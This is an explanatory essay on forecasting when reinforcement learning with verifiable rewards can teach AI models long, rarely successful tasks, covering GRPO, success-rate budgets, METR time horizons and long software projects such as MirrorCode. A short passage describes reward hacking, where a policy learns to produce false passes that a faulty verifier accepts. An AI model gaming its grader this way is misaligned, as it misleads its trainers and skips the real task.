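# Forecasting when AI will learn long tasks that rarely succeed and can only be checked at the end

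## What verifier-driven training needs from a task

Verifier-driven training is a way to improve AI models, chiefly the large language models that run chatbots and coding agents. A model attempts a task many times, an automatic check identifies which attempts succeeded, and training makes the model more likely to act as it did in the successful ones. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards; reinforcement learning means learning from rewards. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, found that mathematics and programming tasks came first, that office work in spreadsheets, browsers and business software followed, and that interest in longer jobs is growing.

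Longer tasks can be difficult to train on even when a program can check the result. If a model never gets a week-long software project working, for example, every attempt fails the check, and the training has no success to build on.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next action. An attempt is one run at a task, from start to verdict (also called an episode or rollout). The verifier is the procedure that gives the verdict, such as a comparison with an answer key or a suite of software tests. In the simplest case, it returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The success rate, p, is the probability that one attempt by the current policy passes. It depends on both the task and the policy, so p can be near zero for one model and near one for its successor on the same task.

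Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training runs that went wrong, walks through one step of a widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The trainer draws a batch of tasks, and the policy makes a group of attempts at each. The verifier scores every attempt. The algorithm then works out an advantage for each attempt by comparing its reward with the rest of its group:

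advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

Each update raises the probability of actions in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for actions in attempts with a negative advantage. A cap limits how much one update can change these probabilities. The updated policy then generates the next batch of attempts. Generating attempts takes most of the training time, even on short problems.

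If one attempt in a group of eight passes, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. The update moves the policy strongly towards what worked. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average of 0, so every advantage is 0. The update then treats an attempt that came within a step of the answer the same as gibberish. The advantages are also 0 when all eight pass, but in that case the policy has little left to learn on that task.

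This happens often. When p is small, the chance that a group contains both a pass and a failure is roughly the group size times p (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*), so on hard tasks nearly all groups contain only failures. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) counted the problems on which a seven-billion-parameter model earned no reward. On a standard set of competition mathematics, the share was 41.7% before training and 39.3% after one full pass through the data. On a harder set, it fell from 79.2% to 77.5%. They also caution that many training set-ups include a second term that pulls the policy back towards its starting point, and that this term still acts when every advantage is zero, so the model can drift while it learns nothing.

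In Verma's first serious run, the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was beyond anything the model could do. In a later run, about 70% of steps had zero reward and Verma was about to stop it, but the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps. All-failure groups therefore waste computing time, but they stop learning only when there are no mixed groups. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems with no correct attempt and a model's performance during training. Weaker models fail more problems, which accounts for part of this correlation.

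### A key behind many rooms

In the Farama Foundation's *Locked Room*, a small game for testing reinforcement learning, one of six rooms is locked and its key is in another. The player must fetch the key, carry it to the right door, unlock it and walk to the goal. *Key Corridor*, a related game from the same foundation, gives no clue about where the key is. A beginner who moves at random and scores only at the end will almost never score, and a player who reaches the locked door with the key scores no higher than one who has made no progress.

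Tasks that rarely succeed and can only be checked at the end have a sparse reward, which is zero almost everywhere and arrives, if at all, when the attempt is over. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a household robot that is rewarded only when it reaches the coffee machine. Ladosz, Weng and colleagues (2022) observe that in search and rescue, thousands of decisions may come before any outcome is visible.

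Hard exploration is the problem of finding a first reward when ordinary trial and error almost never reaches one. Lilian Weng's *Exploration Strategies in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) associates it with rewards that are very sparse or misleading. Ecoffet and colleagues encountered this problem with a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf, sometimes behind a latched door. A standard algorithm trained on the task for a billion frames without receiving any reward. The best-known case of hard exploration is the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

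A model can learn from a sparse reward if it sometimes succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, show this with a puzzle about star-shaped networks. The model receives a list of connections and must name the path from the centre to the end of one arm, and the verifier only marks the answer right or wrong. On a star with three arms of three nodes, a small language model started with a success rate of about 20% and learned the task under all four training methods. On a star with ten arms of ten nodes, the reward was equally sparse, but the same model never produced a correct path under any of the methods. Three of the four had features meant to help when rewards are scarce, such as scoring individual steps or encouraging varied answers.

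The large star is a rare-success task, meaning that success can be checked but is so unlikely that an affordable number of attempts produces few successes or none. Because this definition depends on the budget, a task can leave the category when attempts become cheaper or when models improve.

Prakash and Buvanesh did get the model to solve the large star without changing the algorithm, by making half of the training puzzles medium-sized, with five arms of five nodes. The model could sometimes solve those, and in time it solved the large ones too. A model trained only on the medium stars already solved about 65% of the large ones. This is an example of transfer, which is success on a task that comes from training on other tasks, with no reward from the task itself. The choice of practice puzzles mattered a good deal. Stars with only two arms taught the model to try two branches and stop,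 while stars with very short arms taught it to look the answer up in the list, and neither habit worked on the large star. The experiment also favours transfer because the hard puzzle is a larger version of the medium one, whereas a week of research differs from an hour of research in more than length.

Several people who build training tasks for a living told Barber and Denain that they wanted the model to succeed on a task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested also including some tasks with a 0% success rate, since these become learnable after some training on the rest.

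### Verifier's law

The best-known statement of what can be trained this way is verifier's law, proposed by the AI researcher Jason Wei. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), he argues that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will therefore solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". Wei lists five properties that make a task trainable, and the locked-room game can be checked against each.

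| Property | What it requires | Locked-room game |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes: the player reaches the goal or does not |
| Fast to verify | A check takes a few seconds | Yes |
| Scalable to verify | Many solutions can be checked at once | Yes: copies of the game can run side by side |
| Low noise | The verdict closely follows real quality | Yes |
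| Continuous reward | Many solutions to one problem are easy to rank | No: every failure scores zero |

The game meets the first four requirements perfectly and still gives a beginner nothing to learn from. Wei acknowledges that most benchmarks lack a continuous reward, but says that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems produces one. That works for comparing models but helps less with training. If a policy can solve thirty problems out of a hundred, the average is 0.3 and can rise, but the other seventy still produce groups of attempts that all fail. The policy can learn those only if practice on the thirty transfers to them. With a single task, the average is zero if every attempt fails.

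The law also depends on what "possible to solve" means. If it means that a solution exists, the law covers the locked room and the ten-armed star but doesn't indicate when a model will solve them. If it means that the current policy can find a solution within a practical number of attempts, the law is much safer to rely on, but a forecaster has to establish that condition first. A success rate of zero doesn't show which condition a task meets. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees warned that such a task may be infeasible, unless a person has solved it independently.

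When Wei gives a timeframe, he makes a more careful claim than the law. He expects solvable problems with all five properties to be solved within a few years. His example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones. Every valid packing has a size, so even poor packings can be compared.

### Hard to verify, slow to verify, rarely achieved

When someone says that a task is hard to learn through verifier-driven training, it helps to ask what the verifier would do if given a correct solution today.

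When a task is hard to verify, nobody can be sure whether an attempt succeeded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an example from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Scoring them required expert judgement, which no one can call on thousands of times inside a training loop.

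If a task is slow to verify, the result would be clear but would come late. Wei's example is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which takes years to test.

Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Rare success is a separate difficulty, because a better or faster verifier does not fix it. The verifier would accept a correct solution at once, but the policy never produces one.

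Slow verification makes rare success a bigger problem. If one attempt in a thousand passes, finding a success takes a thousand checks on average. Done one after another, these take about 17 minutes if each check takes a second, but about 19 years if each takes a week in a laboratory. Running the checks in parallel shortens the wait, but the laboratory still has to do a thousand weeks of work.

Training also needs a reliable verifier, because GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false passes (*Checking the Checkers*, 2026). If one attempt in 10,000 truly succeeds and the verifier wrongly passes one failure in 1,000, there are about ten false passes for every real one, and the policy mostly learns to produce false passes. This is usually called reward hacking, which means scoring well with the grader without doing what the task intended.

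### What changes when attempts are long

Even a first success may teach little if the attempt was long. A verdict at the end doesn't help with credit assignment, which means finding out which actions caused the attempt to succeed or fail. Agrawal and colleagues point out that plain GRPO applies the same advantage to every word of an attempt. According to *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026), when agents take many actions, training this way can reinforce useless steps because they occurred in a success and suppress good ones because they occurred in a failure.

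Long tasks often provide run-time feedback, though, meaning signals the agent can see and act on during an attempt, whether or not they count as reward. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally separates this feedback from reward. Between actions the agent receives observations, such as the output of a tool. Reward is given on completion, sometimes for progress along the way, and is otherwise zero. A coding agent that sees a test fail can fix the fault and rerun the test, repeatedly if necessary, and still receive only a single reward of 1 at the end. The essay *rethinking verifiability* contrasts a coding task that comes with its own tests, which let the agent correct itself along the way, with a competition problem that can be checked only against a hidden answer. So two tasks of equal length with the same pass-or-fail reward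 may have very different success rates.

The standard measure of a task's length is the working time a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The horizon does not measure how long the model can run or how often it succeeds on a particular task. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% average can therefore include many tasks on which every attempt fails.

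Tenfold increases in task length also differ in how difficult they are for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier for AI than the jump from 30 minutes to five hours. By May 2026, METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks.

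### The forecaster's question

A forecast of whether and when a model will learn a task that a verifier can check, but that current models almost never complete, starts with the success rate and the price of the first few successes. If models succeed 3% of the time and each attempt costs a few dollars, there may be no obstacle at all. The next consideration is the kind of task, because software projects, autonomous research and laboratory studies differ in how much feedback they offer during a run and how soon the verifier returns a result.

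If success is rare and expensive, the forecaster needs to check whether trainers have a way to work around that. They may be able to reward subgoals, which are intermediate results that can be recognised before the final goal is reached. They may also have a partial-credit grader, which scores how good or how complete an attempt is, or demonstrations, which are recorded successes by a person or another model. Before giving a date, the forecaster should also consider the history of hard-exploration games, which gives some idea of how long such remedies took to arrive when nobody had them at the outset. Transfer can change the estimate at any stage, because training on other tasks may raise the success rate above zero before anyone has trained on the task in question.

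## Estimating how rare success is and what the first successes cost

When current models rarely or never complete a task, a forecaster needs to know the success rate, p, and the cost of each attempt. Together they determine how much the first successes cost, how long they take to arrive and how often a training group contains anything to learn from. Anyone with access to the model can estimate p by running trial attempts before training starts. Verma instead found out during training, after running 156 steps with zero reward.

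### From a success rate to a budget

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. At p = 0.001, that is 1,000 attempts. The average makes a poor budget, because the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which is still about 37% after 1,000 attempts. A buyer who wants a 95% chance of at least one success has to bring the chance of total failure down to 5%:

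(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

At p = 0.001, this comes to about 3,000 attempts. Suppose each attempt at a long software project costs $100 in computing. The first success costs $100,000 on average, and reaching a 95% chance of at least one success costs about $300,000. If an attempt lasts three days and 1,000 can run at once, the 3,000 attempts take nine days, compared with almost 25 years if they run one after another.

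An estimate of the price of an attempt also needs a date, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, as Epoch AI notes in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

One success isn't enough to train on, because GRPO learns only from groups that contain both passes and failures. In a group of G attempts, the chance that all pass is p^G and the chance that all fail is (1 − p)^G, so:

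chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The table applies these formulas to groups of 16 and attempts that cost $100 each.

| Success rate (p) | Average attempts to first success | Attempts for a 95% chance | Cost of that chance | Mixed groups (G = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | about 30 | $3,000 | 81% |
| 1% | 100 | about 300 | $30,000 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 3,000 | $300,000 | 1.6% |
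| 0.01% | 10,000 | about 30,000 | $3 million | 0.16% |

When the success rate is below about 1%, a task that succeeds a tenth as often takes ten times as many attempts to solve once and produces a tenth as many useful groups, meaning groups that contain both successes and failures. The people who told Barber and Denain that they wanted a success rate of at least 2–3% were avoiding this range. At 2%, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing both.

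### What a run of failures shows

If N attempts have all failed, the same formula puts p below roughly 3/N with 95% confidence. After 300 failures, for example, p is probably below 1%. This is only an upper limit, and the true rate could be 0.9% or even zero. At $100 an attempt, the first success would cost about $11,000 on average if the rate is 0.9%, but no budget would be large enough if it is zero.

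Published evaluations often make far fewer attempts. METR runs each model six times on each task. The 3/N shortcut is too rough for so few runs, and the exact upper limit on the success rate after six failures is 39%. METR found that GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, those that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The tasks in that third can therefore be very different. If GPT-5 could pass a task one time in five, it would still fail all six attempts about a quarter of the time, and the task would be easy to train on. Another task in the same third might be completely out of reach.

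How much a model can learn also depends on how its successes are spread across tasks. Suppose a model averages 10% on a set of ten tasks. If it has a 10% chance on each, 81% of groups of 16 attempts are mixed, and the model can learn from all ten tasks. If it always passes one task and never passes the other nine, the average is the same but no group is ever mixed. To make a forecast about a particular task, a forecaster needs attempts at that task, or at least a benchmark's results for each task rather than its overall score.

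Faulty equipment can also make success look rarer than it is. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps operated by writing code. Runs levelled off at around 47% of tasks completed before they stabilised the servers, and comparable runs afterwards reached 73–74%. If only the score is recorded, a server crash and a failed attempt both appear as zero, so it is worth reading some of the failures before concluding that a model can't do the task.

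### Length and error recovery

Trial attempts can be too expensive when a task takes days, and nobody can run them on a model that doesn't exist yet. A rough alternative is to estimate p from the success rates of the task's individual steps. Suppose a project has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The success rate is then 0.9^100, or about one in 37,650.

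Now suppose that the agent catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, perhaps because tests reveal them. Only 1% of steps then leave a lasting error, so the success rate is 0.99^100, or about 37%. That is almost 14,000 times the rate without repairs, with steps just as hard and a project just as long.

In general, if a task has n steps, the agent makes a mistake on a share e of them and it repairs a share r of its mistakes:

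p = (1 − e(1 − r))^n ≈ exp(−n × e × (1 − r))

The exponent contains the number of steps multiplied by the share of mistakes left unrepaired, so cutting that share to a tenth has about the same effect as making the task a tenth as long. If the project grows to 1,000 steps, the agent that repairs nine mistakes in ten succeeds only about once in 23,000 attempts. It would have to repair 99 in 100 to get back to a 37% success rate.

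This method gives an order of magnitude at best, because small errors in the inputs compound. With no repairs, raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 95% raises the estimated success rate from one in 37,650 to one in 169. The formula also ignores the time repairs take and the new faults they can introduce.

It also assumes that all steps are equally risky. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPARK* that success on long tasks usually depends on a few pivotal decisions. An agent making breakfast is unlikely to fail at opening the fridge, but it may choose a bad substitute for a missing ingredient. If only ten of the 100 steps carry a 10% risk and the rest are safe, the success rate is 35% even if the agent never repairs a mistake. Counting steps can therefore make a task look much harder than it is.

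Wu and colleagues use this idea to get successes with less compute. When the model marks a decision as uncertain, their method continues the attempt from that point in several ways. If one try at a decision is good with probability q, the chance that at least one of B tries is good is 1 − (1 − q)^B. Two tries raise a 30% chance to 51%, and the gains multiply over several decisions. On the hardest level of ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks that can take more than 30 steps, a small model trained this way succeeded 49.2% of the time, compared with 10.9% for ordinary GRPO. Some of the difference may come from the 300 example attempts used to teach the model to mark uncertain decisions. The method also needs an environment that can resume from the middle of an attempt, which is easy in a text simulation and much harder in a laboratory.

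### How much a verdict can teach

Information theory offers a more general argument for pessimism about long tasks. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares verifier-driven training with pre-training, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. He estimates that each token supplies at most 16 bits of information at the start of pre-training and about 3 bits by the end. A pass-or-fail verdict supplies at most one bit for the whole attempt.

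A longer attempt spreads that bit over more tokens. Reasoning models in 2025 often wrote more than 10,000 tokens per problem, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks of about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an attempt took around a million tokens, so the model would have learned less than one bit per million tokens.

Rare success makes these figures worse. As Ord points out in a footnote, a verdict carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time, because a result that everyone expects is hardly informative. The exact amount is:

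bits per verdict = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its pass/fail result carries on average at most about 0.08 bits of information at p = 0.01 and about 0.011 bits at p = 0.001. A model that makes million-token attempts at a task it passes once in a thousand tries therefore gets at most one bit for every 88 million tokens.

Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn, and that training may fall short of them by different amounts. Graded scores could carry more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since a verdict is always relevant to the task, while much of the text on the internet is of little use. He guesses that verifier-driven training can make models very good at the tasks they practise but adds less general ability than pre-training did.

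The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) develops the point about value. Its author at first accepted Ord's reasoning and was puzzled that this kind of training can produce large gains in as few as ten updates. The author suggests, speculatively, that almost all the information in a verdict concerns the task, while most of the information from pre-training is irrelevant to it. A few bits can then be enough if the model is already almost able to do the task.

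*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports an experiment that applied GRPO to a language model with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, but trained only 13. The whole update took up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, and the model reached 91% on a standard set of school mathematics problems. An update that small can't contain arithmetic or English. The model already had both, and training only had to change how it used them.

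An untrained model starting from scratch and picking at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of getting a single token right. According to the essay, older game-playing systems started from scratch, which helps explain why they needed so much practice. Language models start from pre-training, and developers often add mid-training, a further round of prediction on text that resembles the target work, partly to raise the success rate to a usable level before verifier-driven training begins.

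Ord's argument is therefore strongest when the model has to learn the ability itself from the verdicts. Curricula, which start with easier tasks, and transfer from other training both reduce how much it must learn this way. If practice on easier projects raises p from 0.001 to 0.03, the attempts needed for a 95% chance of a first success cost about $10,000 instead of $300,000, and each verdict carries about 17 times as much information. Long attempts remain expensive, but the forecast depends much more on how close the model already is to being able to do the task than on how many tokens each attempt uses.

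### Experiments that start near zero

Prakash and Buvanesh also examined why methods designed for scarce rewards failed on their large star puzzle. Two of these methods give feedback on individual steps. One of them, VinePPO, has the model complete the solution several times from just before each step and several times from just after it, then checks whether the step made success more likely. If none of these attempts succeeds, both estimates are zero and the step gets no credit. VinePPO therefore still depends on the model sometimes reaching the right answer, even though it evaluates every step.

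Prakash and Buvanesh then gave the other method help from stronger models that could solve the large puzzle about 65% or 85% of the time. This did produce feedback on 50% to 60% of steps, but the model being trained still failed and often ended up repeating characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect the stronger models were too different from the model being trained for their judgements to be useful.

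Easier practice puzzles helped only if they taught the right habits, but a trainer may not need to know in advance which ones will. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed the large puzzles with equal numbers of all three easier kinds, including the two that had been useless on their own, the model learned to solve the large ones. Forecasters can therefore treat a broad supply of related, easier tasks as a good sign, even if nobody knows which ones will help.

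The experiment used one puzzle, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and groups of only five attempts, and each run stopped after 24 hours or 1,000 updates. Even at a success rate of 1% per attempt, about 95% of groups that small would contain no success. The results don't rule out that many more attempts would have found a correct path.

Pu and colleagues argue that too few attempts explain much of the apparent ceiling on long tasks. Earlier projects on AppWorld used groups of eight or fewer, and some dropped the hardest tasks because they seemed to harm training. At p = 0.05, a group of eight has only a 34% chance of being mixed, while a group of 32 has an 81% chance. A single success in a small group also gets a very large weight, so training on hard tasks is both rare and erratic. Pu and colleagues recommend measuring the success rate on the hardest tasks first and choosing the group size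 to match:

G ≈ ln(1 − desired share of mixed groups) / ln(1 − p)

They tested this with a method called CANOPY, which combines groups of 32 attempts with several measures to keep training stable. They trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on 90 AppWorld tasks. Attempts averaged about 42 turns and earned a reward only if they passed every test. Within about ten updates, every group contained at least one success. On new tasks, with the same limits on turns and text, the model's average success rate rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. A related set-up raised a smaller model's score from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs.

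When Pu and colleagues reduced the group size to eight, the AppWorld result fell by 16.4 percentage points. Dropping the hardest tasks lowered the result by 6.0 points, so these tasks helped once the groups were large enough. However, the run with smaller groups had a quarter as many attempts in total. They acknowledge that they didn't test small groups with the same total, which would show whether group size itself matters. They also trained each version only once.

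CANOPY is good evidence that a success rate of a few per cent need not stop training. It is much weaker evidence about rates of 0.1% or less, because the original model could already do a fair share of the tasks. The recommended group size also grows quickly as success becomes rarer. For 80% of groups to contain both successes and failures, a task with a 5% success rate needs about 32 attempts per group, while a task with a 0.1% success rate needs about 1,600. At $100 an attempt, 1,600 attempts cost $160,000 for one task in one update.

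The AppWorld run used 259,200 attempts and finished in 42 hours on 64 GPUs, because each attempt needed about 37 seconds of one GPU's time. If every attempt had cost $100 and taken three days, the run would have cost about $26 million. Even with 1,000 attempts running at once, it would have taken more than two years, because each of the 90 updates has to wait for new attempts by the latest version of the model. Reusing older attempts would save time, but it can harm training. When Pu and colleagues split each batch into two updates, so that the second used slightly outdated attempts, the result fell by 17.4 points, although the split also changed the number and size of the updates.

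More attempts help only if they differ in ways that could change the outcome. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that had to save a note as a .txt file. The agent needed to open a menu of file types, but ordinary sampling produced many taps in slightly different places on the existing file extension. In the paper's method, the model writes a short strategy and then acts on it. Training adds more randomness to the strategy than to the action, and sometimes prompts the model to improve on a strategy that failed earlier. With this method, some of the agent's taps landed on the menu.

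The main test of whether strategy-guided exploration finds new solutions used 606 hard programming problems. Before training, a model with four billion parameters solved 69% of them at least once in 2,048 attempts, and doubling the number of attempts solved no more. Ordinary GRPO raised its average success rate to 64%, so it mostly made the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Strategy-guided exploration raised the average to 73%, which is above 69%, so the model must have learned at least a couple of dozen problems that it had failed in all 2,048 attempts. On programming problems it hadn't practised, the model succeeded 29.2% of the time after strategy-guided exploration, compared with 22.0% after GRPO and 13.5% before training.

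Of these results, this is the clearest evidence that a long run of failures need not mean a permanent limit, but the margin over the original model's 69% was small. Szot and colleagues also found gains beyond what the original model could achieve in their other three environments (a simulated household, phone tasks and AppWorld). On phone tasks and AppWorld, these gains appeared only when the trained model had repeated attempts at each task. Its average success rate there stayed below the share of tasks the original model could solve at least once. The programming agent could also see the output of its failed programs and try again, which many long tasks don't allow so easily.

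Model size also mattered. Szot and colleagues selected the 144 problems that the four-billion-parameter model had failed on all 256 attempts, which puts p below about 1.2% for each problem. Strategy-guided exploration improved training on these problems for models with four and eight billion parameters, but the success rate of a model with 600 million stayed close to zero with or without it. The smallest model could write strategies, but it wasn't capable enough to write useful ones or carry them out.

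## Judging multi-day software projects

A software project that would take a person several weeks can have a reward as sparse as the locked-room game's, with a single pass or failure after thousands of actions. But the agent is usually much better off than the game's player because it gets feedback when it runs its code. By the error formula, using test results to fix nine in ten mistakes helps the agent about as much as cutting the project to a tenth of its length.

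A forecaster who knows only that a project takes three months therefore knows rather little about its success rate. What the agent can check along the way matters more.

### Tests the agent can run for itself

Ryan Greenblatt made this argument in April 2026 in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), published by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. On suitable projects, the agent first writes a set of tests or benchmarks, then improves the program against them until its budget runs out. A bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project, because a later test usually exposes it. The tests can also be wrong, so Greenblatt suggests having several models write them separately or extending them as the work goes on.

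The loop works best when good tests are easy to write and quick to run, and when failures show what to fix. It also helps if the project needs few new ideas. Much software consists of many separate, familiar jobs, which an agent can finish one at a time. Software that depends on a clever algorithm is harder to build this way, because small repairs to a poor design may never produce a good one.

Greenblatt distinguishes tasks that the agent can easily check for itself, tasks that a trainer can check but the agent can't, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks performance drops much more when the agent loses the ability to check its work than when the trainer loses it too. He explains this by saying that easy checking lets developers train on such tasks and measure their progress, and also lets the finished model correct itself during each run. An answer key hidden from the agent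 helps only with training and measurement. This is his impression from working with the models, and he offers no controlled comparison.

Greenblatt estimated that the models publicly available on 1 March 2026 had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on well-specified software that needs few new ideas, with a budget of about what the human work would cost. He thought this horizon was about 20 times the one on METR's task suite, and that more than 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected about four times. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a measured horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time. Twenty times that is 240 hours, or six working weeks.

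He also thought that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, which would mean four to six hours for the same model. If these estimates are right, a model's horizon can be 40 to 60 times longer on one kind of software work than on another.

Greenblatt tried the approach on two projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. He spent one or two hours writing guidance and used a scaffold, which is software that organises a model's work and prompts it to continue. He judged that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work. One resulting program nearly beat a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. The agents also prioritised poorly and tended to stop too early, so he had to remind them to keep going. He didn't disclose what the projects were, so these estimates are hard for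 others to check.

### Projects that agents have rebuilt

Greenblatt mentioned forthcoming results on copying existing programs, which are much better documented. Rein (2026) announced the first of them for METR in April, in *MirrorCode*. METR funded the benchmark and developed it with Epoch AI. An agent gets documentation, example tests and a program that it can run but whose source code it can't read. It has to write a new program that produces exactly the same output.

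The agent can run the visible tests any number of times without ending the attempt. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests, so an agent can't succeed by storing the expected answers in a table. The new program counts as a solution only if it passes all of the hundreds or thousands of tests for its target.

In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the main example is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed one that involved editing date annotations.

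The agent fell one test short, which is a failure under the benchmark's strict rule. A reward based on the same rule would be as sparse as in the locked room. The agent still got that close because it could find its mistakes without any reward.

Models still failed many tasks when they had run-time feedback. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 solved 56% of MirrorCode, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. All the tested models could reliably rebuild the small programs, but none completely rebuilt a large one. Most failed attempts still passed at least 90% of the tests, so the models were making progress that pass-or-fail scoring would miss. Stronger models have been released since.

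The target programs are open source, so the models may have seen their code during pre-training. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild others that did. Memorisation may have helped, but it probably doesn't explain most of the results.

In February 2026, Claude also wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer. Greenblatt describes the work as almost entirely autonomous. Cotra groups the compiler with a web browser and a port of a very large game as well-specified projects that would take people many weeks or months. Agents completed them imperfectly, but better than most people expected and than the agents' measured time horizons suggested.

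All of these projects came with a test oracle, a source of correct answers to compare against. MirrorCode supplies the original program, and anyone writing a C compiler can check it against existing compilers. The projects are therefore strong evidence about AI's ability to rebuild existing software, but much weaker evidence about its ability to invent new software.

### Training on projects this large

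Training on a long project can be slow and expensive even if an agent is able to finish it. A single run of one of MirrorCode's largest tasks took Epoch AI 19 days and cost $2,600, with no human intervention. A group of 16 such attempts would cost about $42,000. If training needed 90 updates, as the AppWorld run did, and each update waited for a new group of attempts, it would take 4.7 years.

Trainers are therefore more likely to use smaller projects and rely on the skills transferring to larger ones. *ProgramGym* (2026) describes an automated way to make these smaller projects. The pipeline takes existing software and produces a reference program, its documentation, a set of tests and a sealed-off computer for the agent to work on. The agent can run the reference program but not read its code. With enough open-source programs of different sizes, a trainer could build a series of projects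 that gradually get harder.

The same limit applies to every task made this way. *ProgramGym* points out that a finite set of tests can only show that two programs agree on the inputs tested. The rebuilt program may behave differently on other inputs.

### One long project or many short ones

A commenter on Greenblatt's essay gave a different explanation for the impressive results. These projects may take months, but they are easy to divide and delegate. An unlimited supply of engineers could do one even if each worked on it for only a few days and knew little about the rest of the project. An engineer would pick a failing test, run the original program to see what should happen, and write the missing piece. They would then run the other tests to check whether the change had broken anything, and hand the project to the next engineer.

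If a team like that could finish the project, an agent needs a horizon of only a few days to finish it too. The commenter expected such a team to make many mistakes where the tests didn't cover the code, and to write code that was hard to maintain. AI rebuilds seem to have roughly the same faults. On this account, the results are due in large part to how easily the work divides, and training on similar tasks explains only part of them.

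Greenblatt largely agreed. He thought it reasonably likely that the horizon would be only a few days if measured this way. But his own estimates assumed AI spending of 1% to 100% of what people would cost, not unlimited labour. He also expected agents to become especially good at divided work, because they can absorb a project's written notes very quickly.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts for a project that is hard to divide. Suppose a team designing a new database has to choose how to store the data before it writes anything else. The team may not discover a poor choice until the whole system is running, and small repairs won't fix it. An agent's success at rebuilding existing programs is little evidence that it would choose well.

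If a project can be divided into pieces, the prospects for training are good under either explanation. Each piece is a short task with its own test, so successes are common and attempts take little compute. A practical way to judge a proposed project is to ask whether a succession of competent engineers could complete it, each with a few days and the previous engineer's notes. The engineers would need tests as much as an agent does, because without tests a newcomer wouldn't know what was broken or whether a change had helped.

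### What METR's time horizons can add

Forecasts about long software tasks usually start from METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it by timing people with relevant expertise and then running models on the same tasks. According to Fithian, about four software engineers typically attempted each of the 228 tasks that METR used until this autumn. METR took the geometric mean of the successful engineers' times as the task's length. For the 29% of tasks with too few valid times, it used an expert's estimate instead.

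Each model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve to its results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

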